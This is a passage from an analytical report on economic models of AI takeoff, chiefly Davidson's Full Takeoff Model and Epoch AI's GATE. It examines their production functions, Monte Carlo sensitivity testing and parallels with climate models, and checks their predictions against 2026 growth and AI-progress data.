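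For example, suppose σ is 0.3, labor's share of costs is 65%, and wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of machines. If the set of automated tasks stays fixed, capital per worker rises by 0.3%. If companies also automate tasks that make up 0.1% of total costs, they use about 0.29% more capital and 0.15% less labor, which raises capital per worker by another 0.44%. An economist would then measure an elasticity of 0.74.

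The measured elasticity thus depends on how many tasks are close to the point where a machine costs as much as a person. AI could bring many tasks to that point at once, and the elasticity would jump. Once companies had automated those tasks, it would fall back toward 0.3. An estimate based on past data could be too low during the transition and too high afterward.

Jones and Tonetti's model improves on a fixed elasticity between capital and labor. But it still uses one σ for all tasks and treats capital as a single total that can move from any task to any other, so Robinson's objection applies to it too.

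### Tasks and goods that don't exist yet

When Charles Cobb and Paul Douglas published their production function in 1928, American industry made steel, cars and railway equipment. Felipe and McCombie contrast that economy with one led by companies such as Netflix and Amazon. A list of tasks weighted by 1928 wages would have left out much of what people now do for a living, and Davidson's list, weighted by 2020 wages, may leave out just as much of the work people do in the future.

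In a model with a fixed list of tasks, "full automation" means that AI can do everything on the list, which may not be all the work there is. Suppose AI can do 90% of the work on the original list, but new work that only people can do now makes up a fifth of the economy. AI can then do only 72% of all work. In *GATE*, Epoch AI acknowledges that some commentators expect new human tasks to prevent full automation, but omits such tasks because they would make the model much harder to solve.

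Taken literally, a model of weak links implies that inventing a new kind of work reduces output. In Jones and Tonetti's equation with σ at 0.5, one unit each of two tasks gives half a unit of output. Adding a third task, also with one unit, lowers output to a third of a unit.

Jones and Tonetti avoid this by keeping the tasks fixed and adding new ways to do them. Farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plow, and now with a tractor guided by GPS. This works across the economy only if the tasks are as broad as "treat the sick", which makes it harder to say what share of them AI has automated. They also tried a version in which new goods add to output, and found that it made many of the same predictions.

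New tasks could raise or lower growth. If AI can do them from the start, the growing supply of AI labor has more to do. If only people can do them and customers won't accept a substitute, growth stays closer to the pace at which people become more productive.

### What counts as output

Suppose AI services make up 10% of spending and human services the other 90%. The quantity of AI services then rises 1,000-fold, while their price falls so far that they make up only 5% of spending. The quantity of human services doesn't change. Total output has risen 101-fold if measured at the old prices, but by 5% if measured at the new ones.

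American statisticians take a geometric average of the two answers and update the prices every year. This method gives a rise of about 1.7-fold if the change is spread over decades and about tenfold if it all happens in one year. So if two economies started and finished with the same goods, the one that changed faster would appear to have grown six times as much. Real change is unlikely to be that abrupt, but the faster growth is, the less reliably a figure such as 30% a year measures how much better off people are.

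GATE has only one kind of output, so this problem arises only when someone compares its forecasts with official statistics. But Baqaee and Farhi point out that a single measure of output may not exist if people change what they buy as they become richer, which they do in practice. For example, a household whose income rises tenfold doesn't buy ten times as much bread. *GATE* lists such income effects among its omissions.

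Much output is already hard to measure. Felipe and McCombie estimate that about 80% of it has no physical measure. Statisticians usually value government services at cost, with little or no allowance for higher productivity. If AI cut the cost of running a permit office from $10 million to $1 million, this method could show a 90% fall in output, even though everyone still got their permits. The measured output of British finance, before adjusting for inflation, grew at its fastest pace on record in the last quarter of 2008, during the banking crisis.

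In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson acknowledges that output can be a poor guide to AI's abilities, but includes it because it tends to go along with military power, technological progress and productive capacity. His main measure, takeoff time, avoids the problem of prices but depends on a fixed list of tasks.

### Golub's review of GATE

In a review that Epoch AI published, Ben Golub describes GATE's constant ρ as a significant limitation. He cites work by Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs, in which the relationship between people and AI changes as AI improves. AI that does routine work can make experienced professionals more valuable, but better AI might later supervise or replace them. Golub thinks many of GATE's qualitative predictions could be fragile if ρ changes over time or differs greatly across the economy.

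Epoch AI concedes in *GATE* that the real patterns are probably much richer and will evolve. Users can run the model with different values of ρ, but ρ stays fixed within each run. With half of all tasks automated, a fall from GATE's σ to Jones and Tonetti's would more than halve the ceiling on the quantity of labor tasks. If that happened partway through, it could stop growth that the model projects will continue. Golub doesn't ask Epoch AI to add a changing ρ to this version, and nobody has good data on how it would change.

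His only real disagreement, he says, is with how GATE treats "digital workers" as labor that the economy can accumulate. He thinks the economy instead accumulates ideas, software and specialized physical capital. A company can start an AI system when it has a problem to solve and shut it down afterward, so the worker itself isn't a stock.

Whether AI counts as labor or capital is mostly a dispute about words, since GATE already calculates the number of digital workers from chips and algorithms, but the distinction matters when comparing the model with data. National accounts would record payments for chips as capital income, while GATE counts the work those chips do as labor. After full automation, the statistics would show nearly all income going to capital, but the weight on labor tasks in GATE would still be 0.65.

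Golub also wanted a fuller discussion of new tasks, such as taking part in trials of drugs that AI has developed. He questioned why larger models should need less computing to run a given task, when the largest models usually have the highest price per token (a short piece of text). Larger models may solve problems more directly, but he wanted Epoch AI to explain this. He asked what would happen if trends that look exponential turned out to be S-curves. He also suggested simulating taxes and subsidies on AI investment, noting that companies may invest too little in AI research but may also invest too much, because they don't bear all the risks.

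Despite these criticisms, he recommended publication and thought the paper could appear in a leading economics journal. He also praised Epoch AI for taking bottlenecks seriously, which he thinks many technology leaders fail to do.

### Why use one anyway?

Solow defended the aggregate production function in 1957 by arguing that anyone who studies the whole economy needs relationships between totals. This applies to skeptics too, since someone who predicts that growth will stay at 3% is also making a claim about total output, usually without writing down how that output depends on AI. Baqaee and Farhi think Robinson's side won the argument about capital but failed to change economics because it offered no workable replacement.

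They propose instead to derive the aggregate from individual producers, which computers and detailed data now make feasible for the existing economy. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) starts from even smaller units, the steps that make up a job. In its theory, AI can do several steps in a row without a person in between, so a small improvement in AI can produce a disproportionately large gain. For example, if AI gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes a ten-step chain 35% of the time, but at 99% per step it completes the chain 90% of the time. The model can still be written as a CES function, so a simple equation can sometimes summarize a complicated process. However, the function's parameters may change as AI improves, and no one can collect data from the producers of a fully automated economy.

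Golub values GATE's equations because they provide "a starting point to argue about", which is close to Epoch AI's stated aim. A critic can change ρ and see what happens, which is impossible with a vague prediction that AI will transform the economy. This is a good reason to write the equations down, but a much weaker reason to believe the output figures after labor has become a thousand times as abundant. Modelers could make those figures easier to check by also forecasting physical quantities, such as homes built or electricity generated, which don't depend on which year's prices a statistician uses.

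## Which parameters dominate, and how uncertainty is handled

Someone who accepts a model's equations must still choose values for its parameters, most of which have not been measured well. Davidson and Epoch AI tested the FTM by changing its inputs one at a time and then running it 10,000 times with random inputs. For GATE, Epoch AI instead offers ready-made sets of values and optional features that users can switch on.

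### The FTM's seven most important inputs

Davidson gave each input a "conservative" value, which slows takeoff, and an "aggressive" value, which speeds it up. He then moved one input at a time between its two values, kept the rest fixed, and ranked the inputs by their effect on takeoff time.

| Rank | Input | Why it matters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Training requirement | Limits the size of the gap and affects how fast developers can cross it |
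| 2 | Effective FLOP gap | Sets how far effective compute has to rise during takeoff |
| 3 | Penalty for parallel research | Sets how much research speeds up when AI multiplies the number of researchers |
| 4 | Software returns | Determines how quickly better algorithms become harder to find |
| 5 | How much easier research is to automate than other work | Determines how much AI is already helping research when takeoff begins |
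| 6 | Strength of bottlenecks in research | Limits the gain from automating only some research tasks |
| 7 | Cap on replacing training with longer thinking time | Determines how small a training run can be and still lead to full automation |

A low training requirement shortens takeoff because it leaves less room for a gap between today's AI and full automation. It also means takeoff begins while the largest training run still uses a small share of the world's chips, so developers can raise that share quickly. Davidson estimated in 2023 that they could raise it by 3 to 4 orders of magnitude, but that by 2030 they would have room for only 1 to 2.

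The exponent λ in the research equation sets the penalty for parallel research. At Davidson's value of 0.7, ten times as many researchers speed up progress fivefold. At 0.1, they speed it up by only 26%.

The fifth input matters because AI might be able to do most research tasks before it can do 20% of the economy's tasks. Research would then already be moving fast at the start of takeoff. In the Monte Carlo analysis, this possibility shortens the median takeoff from about four years to about three.

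The ranking applies only to takeoff time. With the training requirement fixed, a larger gap lengthens takeoff but brings full automation earlier, because AI that can do 20% of tasks arrives sooner and has longer to speed up research. The ease of substituting one task for another in ordinary production strongly affects world output but isn't on the list, probably because takeoff time measures what AI could do rather than what the economy produces.

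AI's help with research also makes the date of full automation less sensitive to the training requirement. When Davidson raised the requirement from about 10^33 to 10^39 FLOP and widened the gap from 3 to 6 orders of magnitude, the date moved from 2038 to 2050. In Cotra's framework, which doesn't include this help, the same rise in the requirement moves the date from 2043 to 2062.

The ranking also depends on both how strongly an input affects the results and how wide its range is. Plausible training requirements differ by many orders of magnitude, while Davidson's range for the hardware return is only 4.3 to 7.1. An input with a strong effect can therefore rank low because the modeler is fairly sure of its value. Epoch AI, which ran the analysis, calls it superficial.

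### Ten thousand runs

Each run of the Monte Carlo analysis begins with a training requirement drawn from Cotra's distribution. Davidson first raised the distribution's values tenfold and lowered from 10% to 4% the chance that AI needs more compute than evolution used.

For each of the other inputs, the program is equally likely to pick a value between the conservative figure and the best guess or one between the best guess and the aggressive figure. Within each of these ranges, it picks uniformly on a logarithmic scale, so a value between 1 and 2 is as likely as one between 2 and 4. It never picks a value outside the conservative and aggressive figures.

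The draws are also correlated. Davidson imposed a strong correlation between the growth rates of different kinds of AI investment, since heavy investment in chips will probably come with heavy investment in software. He imposed a medium correlation between the training requirement and the gap. The correlation between low requirements and fast investment growth is also medium, and he included it because spending that starts low is easier to multiply.

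Some combinations of sampled values imply that AI could already do more work than it can. With a training requirement of 10^30 FLOP and a gap of 8 orders of magnitude (OOMs), AI could have done a fifth of all cognitive work after a training run of 10^22 FLOP, which developers had far surpassed by 2022. The program rejects any draw in which AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research. It then keeps the training requirement and redraws everything else, because Cotra had already adjusted the requirement to account for such AI not existing. The redrawing lowers the median gap from 4 OOMs to 3.3.

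Davidson's median for the training requirement, about 10^36 FLOP, was higher than many of his colleagues thought likely, so he repeated the analysis with a median of about 10^31.

| | 10th percentile | Median | 80th percentile | 90th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Takeoff time, main analysis | 0.8 years | 2.9 years | 7.6 years | 12.5 years |
| Takeoff time, lower requirement | 0.5 years | 1.7 years | 3.9 years | 6.1 years |
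| Takeoff time, Davidson's final judgment | 0.3 years | 3 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| Full automation, main analysis | 2029 | 2043 | 2070 | 2100 or later |
| Full automation, lower requirement | 2027 | 2033 | 2044 | 2054 |

Changing the distribution of one input moves the median date by ten years. Weighting the two distributions equally gives a median of about 2038.

The takeoff times leave out runs in which full automation doesn't happen by 2100. According to *Monte Carlo analysis*, the project's results page, these are 11% of runs in the main analysis. They probably have slow takeoffs. If all of them had takeoffs longer than 12.5 years, then 12.5 years would be the 80th percentile of all runs instead of the 90th.

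Subtracting one median date from another can also be misleading. The median dates for 20% and 100% automation are 2038 and 2043, five years apart, yet the median takeoff is 2.9 years. A minority of very slow takeoffs widens the gap between the two dates and raises the average takeoff to 5.1 years. On the same page, the median time for economic growth to rise from 5% to 20% a year is 2.4 years, with a 10th to 90th percentile range of 0.7 to 12.2. Those figures assume that businesses use AI without delay.

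More runs would hardly make the results more reliable. With 10,000 runs, the reported median almost certainly lies between the 49th and 51st percentiles of the distribution the program samples from. Small changes to the model or its inputs affect the results more. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, for example, gives medians of 2045 and 3.6 years, presumably from a different version of the model.

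Davidson then adjusted the takeoff times by judgment. He added about 10 percentage points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, mostly because AI's abilities might improve in a sudden jump, which the model can't produce. He estimated about a 6% chance of a jump equal to more than ten years of earlier progress. His 30% allowance for delays would raise the 90th percentile only to about 16 years, but his final figure is 20, so he seems to have widened the slow end of the range further.

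### A toy Monte Carlo

A model with only two inputs shows what correlation and redrawing do:

years of takeoff = gap ÷ speed

The best guess for the gap is 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs), with a range of 2 to 8. The best guess for the speed is 0.5 OOMs a year, with a range of 0.25 to 1. At these best guesses, takeoff lasts eight years. Both inputs follow Davidson's sampling rule, so the percentiles can be calculated exactly.

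| How the program draws the inputs | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independently | 3.7 years | 8.0 years | 17.2 years |
| With small gaps tending to go with high speeds | 3.1 years | 8.0 years | 20.9 years |
| Independently, redrawing any gap above 5 OOMs | 3.3 years | 6.3 years | 12.1 years |
| With the correlation and the redrawing | 2.7 years | 5.7 years | 11.1 years |

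In the second row, half of the runs pair the smallest gaps exactly with the highest speeds and the other half draw the two independently, so their logarithms have a correlation of −0.5. The median stays the same, but both tails get longer because favorable values now tend to occur together, as do unfavorable ones.

The redrawing represents a world where full automation is 5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) away and AI can't yet do 20% of tasks, so a larger gap is impossible. It lowers the median gap from 4 to 3.2 OOMs, close to the change in the FTM, and shortens the slow tail far more than the fast one. The effect is strongest when the inputs are correlated, because the rejected runs then tend to have low speeds as well as large gaps. In that case, the 90th percentile falls by almost half.

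Davidson suspects he made his correlations too strong, which would exaggerate both tails. His sampling rule has the opposite effect because it never draws a value outside the stated range. He doesn't estimate which error is larger.

### GATE's presets and optional features

Users of *GATE* can choose bundles that set the inputs to their median, 5th-percentile or 95th-percentile values. They can also change inputs by hand and compare saved runs side by side.

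When inputs are independent, setting each one to its 95th percentile gives a result more extreme than the 95th percentile. In the toy model, takeoff lasts 2.3 years if both inputs take values that have only a 5% chance of being more favorable, and only 0.5% of runs are faster than that. Adding more inputs makes the result even more extreme, provided that they all push growth in the same direction.

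Ryan Greenblatt complains that GATE's 95th-percentile scenario is too tame. If even extreme inputs produce less than he expects, he probably disagrees with the model's equations and not only with the input values.

Epoch AI built GATE's optional features partly because the default growth looked implausibly fast. In the run that Potlogea and Ho call GATE B, they switched on all three: the research wedge, uncertain investors and no movement of displaced workers. Growth was then 12% when AI could do 40% of tasks, which is about the fastest rate East Asian economies reached in the 20th century. It still became explosive around full automation.

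The test is less cautious than it sounds. Investors in the simulation believe there is a 50% chance that AI will get stuck at automating 30% of tasks, but it never does, because Epoch AI requires the true automation function to reach 100%. The test therefore shows how doubt affects investment, but not what happens if the doubt is justified. If the investors' odds were correct, automation should stop at 30% in half of all runs.

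The model's three optional features can be switched on or off in eight combinations, but Potlogea and Ho report growth only with all three off and with all three on, so readers can't tell which feature slows growth most. They left the features out of the default settings to avoid forcing the model toward a particular answer. That worry is reasonable, but leaving them out is also a modeling choice.

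GATE's solution method limits how widely anyone can test it. The FTM calculates each time step from the one before, so a computer can easily run it thousands of times. Solving GATE requires a search for the best investment plan over many decades, and that search sometimes fails. If it failed in the 5% of runs with the fastest growth, the 95th percentile of the remaining runs would be only about the 90th percentile of all runs, and the chance of very fast growth would look smaller than it is.

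The search also influenced what Epoch AI put in the model. Partly to keep the model solvable, Epoch AI left out the feedback from AI speeding up research throughout the economy, not just in chips and software. With that feedback, growth could head toward infinity, and the planner would have to compare plans in which future consumption has no limit. Epoch AI acknowledges that its growth estimates may be too conservative as a result of the omission.

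### When inputs interact

Changing inputs one at a time can miss the most extreme results. In the toy model, changing only the gap or only the speed gives takeoffs of 4 to 16 years, while changing both gives 2 to 32 years.

The effect of one input can also depend on the values of the others. The five-year delay that Trent Kannegieter got by lowering λ from 0.7 to 0.1 holds only with the FTM's best-guess settings. In the discussion of the *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023*, he and a commenter compared other settings. The same change adds only two years with aggressive settings, which reach full automation in 2027, and more than five years with conservative ones.

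λ still matters in a fast scenario. Counting from 2023, changing it lengthens the best-guess wait from 17 years to 22, or by about 30%, and the aggressive wait from four years to six, or by half. The aggressive scenario's change is smaller in years but larger in proportion, so a ranking of parameters can depend on which measure the modeler reports.

The FTM's outside reviewer, in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, asked Davidson to average each input's effect over many values of the other inputs, and to do the same for pairs of inputs. Statisticians have a standard method for this, called variance-based global sensitivity analysis. It divides the variance of the result among the inputs. An input's share on its own is:

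share of X = variance of (average result for each value of X) ÷ total variance of the result

To calculate input X's share of the variance in the result, the modeler fixes X at one value, averages the result over all the other inputs, and repeats this for other values of X. The more these averages vary, the more X matters. The shares of independent inputs add up to less than 100% when inputs interact, and the remainder measures the interactions.

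In the toy model with independent draws, the gap and the speed each account for 46% of the variance in takeoff time, and their interaction accounts for 7%. If each range covered a factor of 64 instead of 4, the interaction's share would rise to 36%. Wide ranges are common in these models, so tests that vary one parameter at a time could miss much of the variance.

The method needs many runs, but the number is feasible. In a common scheme, each sample point requires two more runs than there are inputs. With 1,000 sample points and the FTM's seven leading inputs, that is 9,000 runs, fewer than Davidson and Epoch AI had already done.

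Correlated inputs are harder to handle. If low training requirements tend to come with fast investment, there is no unique way to measure how much each contributes to a fast takeoff. The reviewer therefore also asked for the plain correlation between each input and the results across all the Monte Carlo runs. These correlations would show which inputs best predict a fast takeoff, even if changing them wouldn't cause one.

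### Ranges that rest on judgment

Every percentile in the FTM's results depends on ranges that Davidson chose. The reviewer thinks some of his evidence for the gap gives only lower limits. If one argument shows that the gap is at least 2 orders of magnitude and another shows that it is at least 5, then it is at least 5, but averaging the two would give 3.5. A larger gap would slow takeoff in the model even if the equations and every other input stayed the same.

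The history of the leading input is another reason for doubt. *AI futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* (2025) traces the method back to Hans Moravec, who compared computers with the number of operations the brain performs each second. In 1988 Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010, but in 1999 he moved the date back 30 years, to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used a similar approach in about 2000, and each predicted the late 2020s.

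A range can also be too narrow because everyone consulted shares an assumption. The reviewer would not have been surprised if AI had matched the brain with only 1% as many connections, which would have put brain-level AI within about one order of magnitude of the systems of the time. Davidson's main distribution gives very early dates little weight, with a 1% chance of full automation before late 2025 and a 10% chance before late 2029. Accounting for the reviewer's view would have required changing the distribution, since more runs from the original one would not have reflected it.

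The Monte Carlo analysis is still useful because it shows what Davidson's beliefs about the separate inputs imply together, which is very hard to work out in one's head. For example, his best guesses give a takeoff of five years, but his full set of beliefs gives a median of about three.

### Doubts about the equations

Epoch AI divides *GATE*'s limitations into uncertain parameter values and simplified structure, and warns that testing more values can't fully address the structural problems. Structural uncertainty is harder to measure because a program can only sample from equations that someone has already specified.

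One structural assumption in the FTM is that a better algorithm multiplies effective compute by the same factor at every scale. The reviewer points to a 2021 study of speech models by Jasha Droppo and Oguz Elibol in which the benefit of a better algorithm grew with scale. They compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. To match a transformer, an LSTM needed compute that grew as the 1.18th power of the transformer's. At that rate, the transformer's advantage would grow by a factor of about 150 between 10^24 and 10^36 FLOP.

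Three advances of this kind would add a factor of about 3 million, or 6.5 OOMs, which is more than the gap in Davidson's best guess. The estimate deserves little trust because it extrapolates from one study of speech recognition far beyond the scales tested. But it shows how a small change to an equation can matter as much as a very large change to the training requirement.

Ordinary inputs can also contain structural assumptions. Suppose a user wants to raise the compute needed for the hardest tasks from 10^36 to 10^39 FLOP, while keeping the compute needed to automate 20% of tasks at 10^32. In the FTM, they do this by raising the requirement by 3 OOMs and widening the gap from 4 to 7. But the FTM's code also uses the gap to space out the easier tasks, so tasks below the 20% mark end up needing less compute. As a result, investors in the model wake up more than two years earlier.

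Some of GATE's limits remain whatever inputs a user chooses. Potlogea and Ho explain that, in GATE, software could improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grew by more than about 1,000% a year. Users therefore can't model a scenario in which software improves that fast while most of the economy barely changes.

Some critics think growth in GATE is too fast because the model leaves out robots and slow adoption, while others think it is too slow because the model leaves out runaway software progress. Given these doubts about the model's structure, Potlogea and Ho recommend moderate confidence, and conclude that both a 1% and a 99% chance of growth above 30% a year by the end of the century are hard to defend. This is sensible, as long as nobody assumes that the errors cancel out. A forecast halfway between very slow adoption and runaway software progress could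 be wrong whichever one happens.

Modelers can also change the equations and check which results still hold, as Jones and Tonetti did when they tried a version of their model with new goods. A forecaster can also weight several models and combine their results. But agreement between the FTM and GATE should count for less than agreement between unrelated models, because both rely on Cotra's work for the training requirement.

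### The same dispute over climate models

Epoch AI calls GATE an "integrated assessment model", a term from climate economics, where such models link economic output to emissions, emissions to warming, and warming to economic damage. Climate economists have argued for years about how much to trust the results.

In 2013 the economist Robert Pindyck called models of climate change and the economy "close to useless" for policy. He argued that modelers choose some inputs arbitrarily, especially the discount rate, and that these inputs greatly affect the results. He also said that the equations for economic damage had no basis in theory or data at high temperatures, and that the models could not be used to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. He thought their precision gave policymakers a false sense of knowledge.

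Much of this applies to GATE. Its planner discounts the future at 5% a year, which strongly affects how much it invests. The straight line from computing power to automated tasks, like the damage equations, extends far beyond anything researchers have observed. GATE's planner also ignores any harm that AI might do. The FTM doesn't need a discount rate because nobody in it chooses investment to maximize welfare, but it does need preset spending rates.

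Defenders of climate models, such as John Weyant, replied that the models help people understand how the parts of a problem interact, even if nobody should take any single forecast literally. Gilbert Metcalf and James Stock emphasized that governments have to weigh the cost of emissions somehow, and favored improving the models over abandoning them. Pindyck preferred to ask experts directly how likely extreme outcomes are. Davidson combined the two approaches, starting with a model's results and adjusting them by judgment to reach his final probabilities.

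Climate and energy modelers have also developed better ways to test uncertainty. IEA-ETSAP's *Research projects* describes a Monte Carlo tool for energy models that handles correlated inputs and can estimate the chance of meeting a policy target. An international energy-modeling program tested the tool on ways to limit warming to 2°C.

Kenneth Gillingham, William Nordhaus and colleagues ran six climate-economy models with the same ranges for population, productivity growth and the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide. They found that uncertainty about these inputs mattered more than the differences between the models. This gives some support to Monte Carlo analysis, although models that share assumptions will also produce similar results where those assumptions are wrong.

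The result may not apply to AI, because climate modelers broadly agree that carbon dioxide warms the planet, while the FTM and GATE differ on whether AI directly adds to the supply of researchers. In *GATE*, Epoch AI says researchers do too few side-by-side comparisons of such models. A useful start would be to run the FTM, GATE, and Jones and Tonetti's model with the same path of automation and the same elasticity of substitution between tasks. Any remaining difference in growth would then come from other parts of the models.

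## How the predictions compare with events

By late 2026, there was enough data to check some of the models' near-term predictions against events. This check is needed because comparing the models with one another can't show whether any of them is right.

| Quantity | Model's number | Measured, or officially forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software efficiency (FTM) | Doubles every 2.5 years | Doubles every 2 to 18 months, depending on the estimate |
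| Chip performance per dollar (FTM) | Doubles about every 3 years after the wake-up | Has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023 |
| Effective compute in the largest training run (FTM) | Grows 0.7 OOMs a year, later 0.4 | Roughly 0.9 to 1.7 OOMs a year |
| Wake-up (FTM) | When AI could readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks | Spending has surged, but nobody has measured the share |
| World growth in 2027 (GATE) | 23% | 3.3 to 3.4% |

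**Software.** Davidson's figure means that algorithms become about 1.3 times as efficient each year. He called it conservative because software efficiency doubled every one to two years in most fields he looked at, and he thought a faster rate would bring full automation two to five years closer. Newer central estimates are all faster, but they vary widely. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates a 1.6-fold gain a year with data and model size held fixed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives about ninefold for the best algorithms, and MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16- to 60-fold for matching what earlier models could do. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's best guess is tenfold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

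The data are therefore inconsistent with Davidson's number, but they don't establish what should replace it. This uncertainty matters a great deal for the feedback loop. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, ran a Monte Carlo analysis in which AI progress accelerated on a fixed stock of chips in 49% of draws. It accelerated in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

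According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the performance of AI chips per dollar has grown by about 49% a year since 2023. This trend depends heavily on one generation of chips, because performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over. The 49% rate is faster than Davidson predicted, but a fairly small change to one input would explain the difference. With his research return of about 5, cumulative research spending would have to grow by 8% a year instead of 5%.

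**The largest training run.** Training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or 0.7 orders of magnitude (OOMs), which by itself equals Davidson's figure for compute and algorithms combined. Gundlach's estimate of software progress raises the total to 0.9 OOMs a year, and Ho's raises it to 1.7. The largest known run has grown more slowly than the trend, from about 3 × 10^24 FLOP in mid-2022 to the 5 × 10^26 that Epoch AI gives for Grok 4, still the record in mid-2026. Companies may have done larger runs without disclosing them, but the known growth of 0.55 OOMs a year is close to what Davidson expected from physical compute, and most of his error was in software.

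**The wake-up.** The surge in AI spending began before AI was visibly adding close to $3 trillion a year, the value that the FTM's 6% mark represents. But the mark refers to what AI *could* readily automate, and whether AI has reached it in the model depends on the disputed rate of software progress. In the FTM, AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks when a training run is equivalent to 10^32 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. A run the size of Grok 4's with 2026 algorithms would be equivalent to 10^27.4 FLOP if algorithms improved at Davidson's rate, 10^29.6 if they improved threefold each year, and 10^32.7 if they improved tenfold. Depending on the rate, the model can therefore put AI in 2026 far short of the 20% mark or well past it.

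The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, expects the world economy to grow by 3.2% in 2026 and 3.3% in both 2027 and 2028, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026). The International Monetary Fund expects 3.4% in 2027, according to Times of Oman's *IMF projects global economic growth of 3.1% in 2026* (2026). These are also forecasts, but GATE can be right only if the world produces $20 trillion more than either organization expects.

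Potlogea and Ho never believed the 23% figure, which assumes that GATE's planner invested $25 trillion in 2025. No one invested that much. With the compute that exists, GATE's default settings imply no new automation by the end of 2026, so they give no reason to expect faster growth. The failed prediction is therefore strong evidence against how GATE models investment, but very weak evidence about how automation affects output.

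### Fast progress, ordinary growth

AI systems have solved famous open problems in mathematics, and they can complete much longer tasks than before. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures the length of software and research tasks by how long they take a skilled person. Tadepalli reports that the length of task AI can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled every four to seven months, or grown three- to eightfold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of achieving a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year.

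Little of this is visible in economic statistics. American output per hour rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports a higher figure, but it is an annualized rate for that quarter alone. Together, the figures imply that the other three quarters averaged about 1.6%. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI has had a small effect on productivity so far and that the recent pickup probably has older causes.

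The OECD credits AI with supporting world growth, but through the investment boom and related trade. Building a data center adds to output even if the AI it runs turns out to be useless. Growth could therefore fall if the boom ended, even while AI was becoming more productive.

Davidson reports the doubling times of three quantities in the FTM at various times before full automation. Each doubling time is the median of the Monte Carlo runs, calculated separately for each quantity.

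| Years before full automation | Chip performance per dollar | Software efficiency | World output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 3.1 years | 2.9 years | 21.1 years |
| 5 | 2.7 years | 2.4 years | 8.4 years |
| 2 | 1.2 years | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |
| 1 | 0.3 years | 0.2 years | 0.7 years |
| Latest data | 1.7 years | 0.3 years (Ho's best guess) | 22 years |

Full automation is at least ten years away judging by world output, two to five years away judging by chips, and only a little over one year away judging by software. The software estimate is the least trustworthy. In the FTM, software speeds up that much only because AI does most of the research, but much of today's speed may simply mean that Davidson's starting rate was too low. The output estimate is probably too long, because the model leaves out the time businesses take to adopt AI.

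### What four explanations predict

Delay, weak links, mismeasurement and a small share of automated tasks could each explain ordinary growth in 2026. They lead to different predictions for the next few years, especially if AI were to stop improving.

| Explanation | If AI keeps improving | If AI stopped improving now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delay | Productivity rises first at companies that have reorganized, then more widely | Growth still rises for years |
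| Weak links | AI does much more work but output rises slowly, and the work it can't do takes a growing share of spending | Growth soon returns to its old rate |
| Mismeasurement | Official growth stays low while corrected statistics and physical quantities rise faster | The gap stops widening |
| Small task share | Output rises soon after AI takes on a wider range of work | Growth stays near 3% |

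Weak links and a small task share are easy to confuse because both imply that AI hasn't automated enough work. They differ in how much further automation would raise output. Suppose AI takes over another 10% of all work. If it only matches the output of the people it replaces, and those people move to other tasks, total output rises by about 11%. If those people stay idle and σ is 0.3, total output rises by less than 5%, even with unlimited AI on the automated tasks.

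A delay before AI measurably raises growth would be consistent with the history of earlier technologies. *千亿美元砸向AI为何未能提升生产率* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, cites the economist Nicholas Bloom's view that steam engines, electric motors, computers and the internet had almost no effect on the wider economy in their first five years, and that major technologies usually need more than ten. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so by this standard the lack of a clear effect would be normal in 2027 but unusual in 2035. According to the OECD, most companies that use AI have yet to reorganize around it, and wider and more intensive use could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points to annual productivity growth. An effect that small would take years to distinguish from normal fluctuations in quarterly data.

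Official statistics understate growth, but by far too little to close the gap with GATE's predictions. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) explains that American statistics miss most of the value Nvidia adds when it designs chips, has contractors make them abroad and sells them there to server makers. When a finished server enters the country, statisticians subtract its full price as an import, but they never recorded Nvidia's part as an export. This has lowered measured American growth by about 0.3 percentage points over the past year, equivalent to less than 0.1 points of world growth. If Nvidia keeps growing at its current pace, the American error could reach almost two points by the end of 2028, so tests of the models then will need to correct for it.

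In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) argue for a larger error. They estimate that American spending on AI computing rose by 142% in 2025, to $219 billion, and that quality-adjusted AI output grew by more than 2,000%. If all of this output had gone to final customers and statisticians had accepted the full quality adjustment, measured American growth would have been roughly 3 percentage points higher. This is an upper limit because businesses use most AI to make other products, and national accounts count such inputs only through what they add to the final product. Korinek and McKelvey also warn that better benchmark scores may not translate into economic value, and they think delay is almost certainly part of the explanation.

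AI's small share of tasks and its slow adoption together seem enough to explain growth so far. The effect of weak links is harder to judge, because they matter most once AI does a large part of the work.

### When does a miss count against a model?

GATE's forecast for 2027 depends on its planner, automation function, production function and assumption of instant adoption all being roughly right. If the forecast fails, at least one of them is wrong. The long-run mechanism, in which people can build AI workers as they build machines, could still be correct if the error is in the timing.

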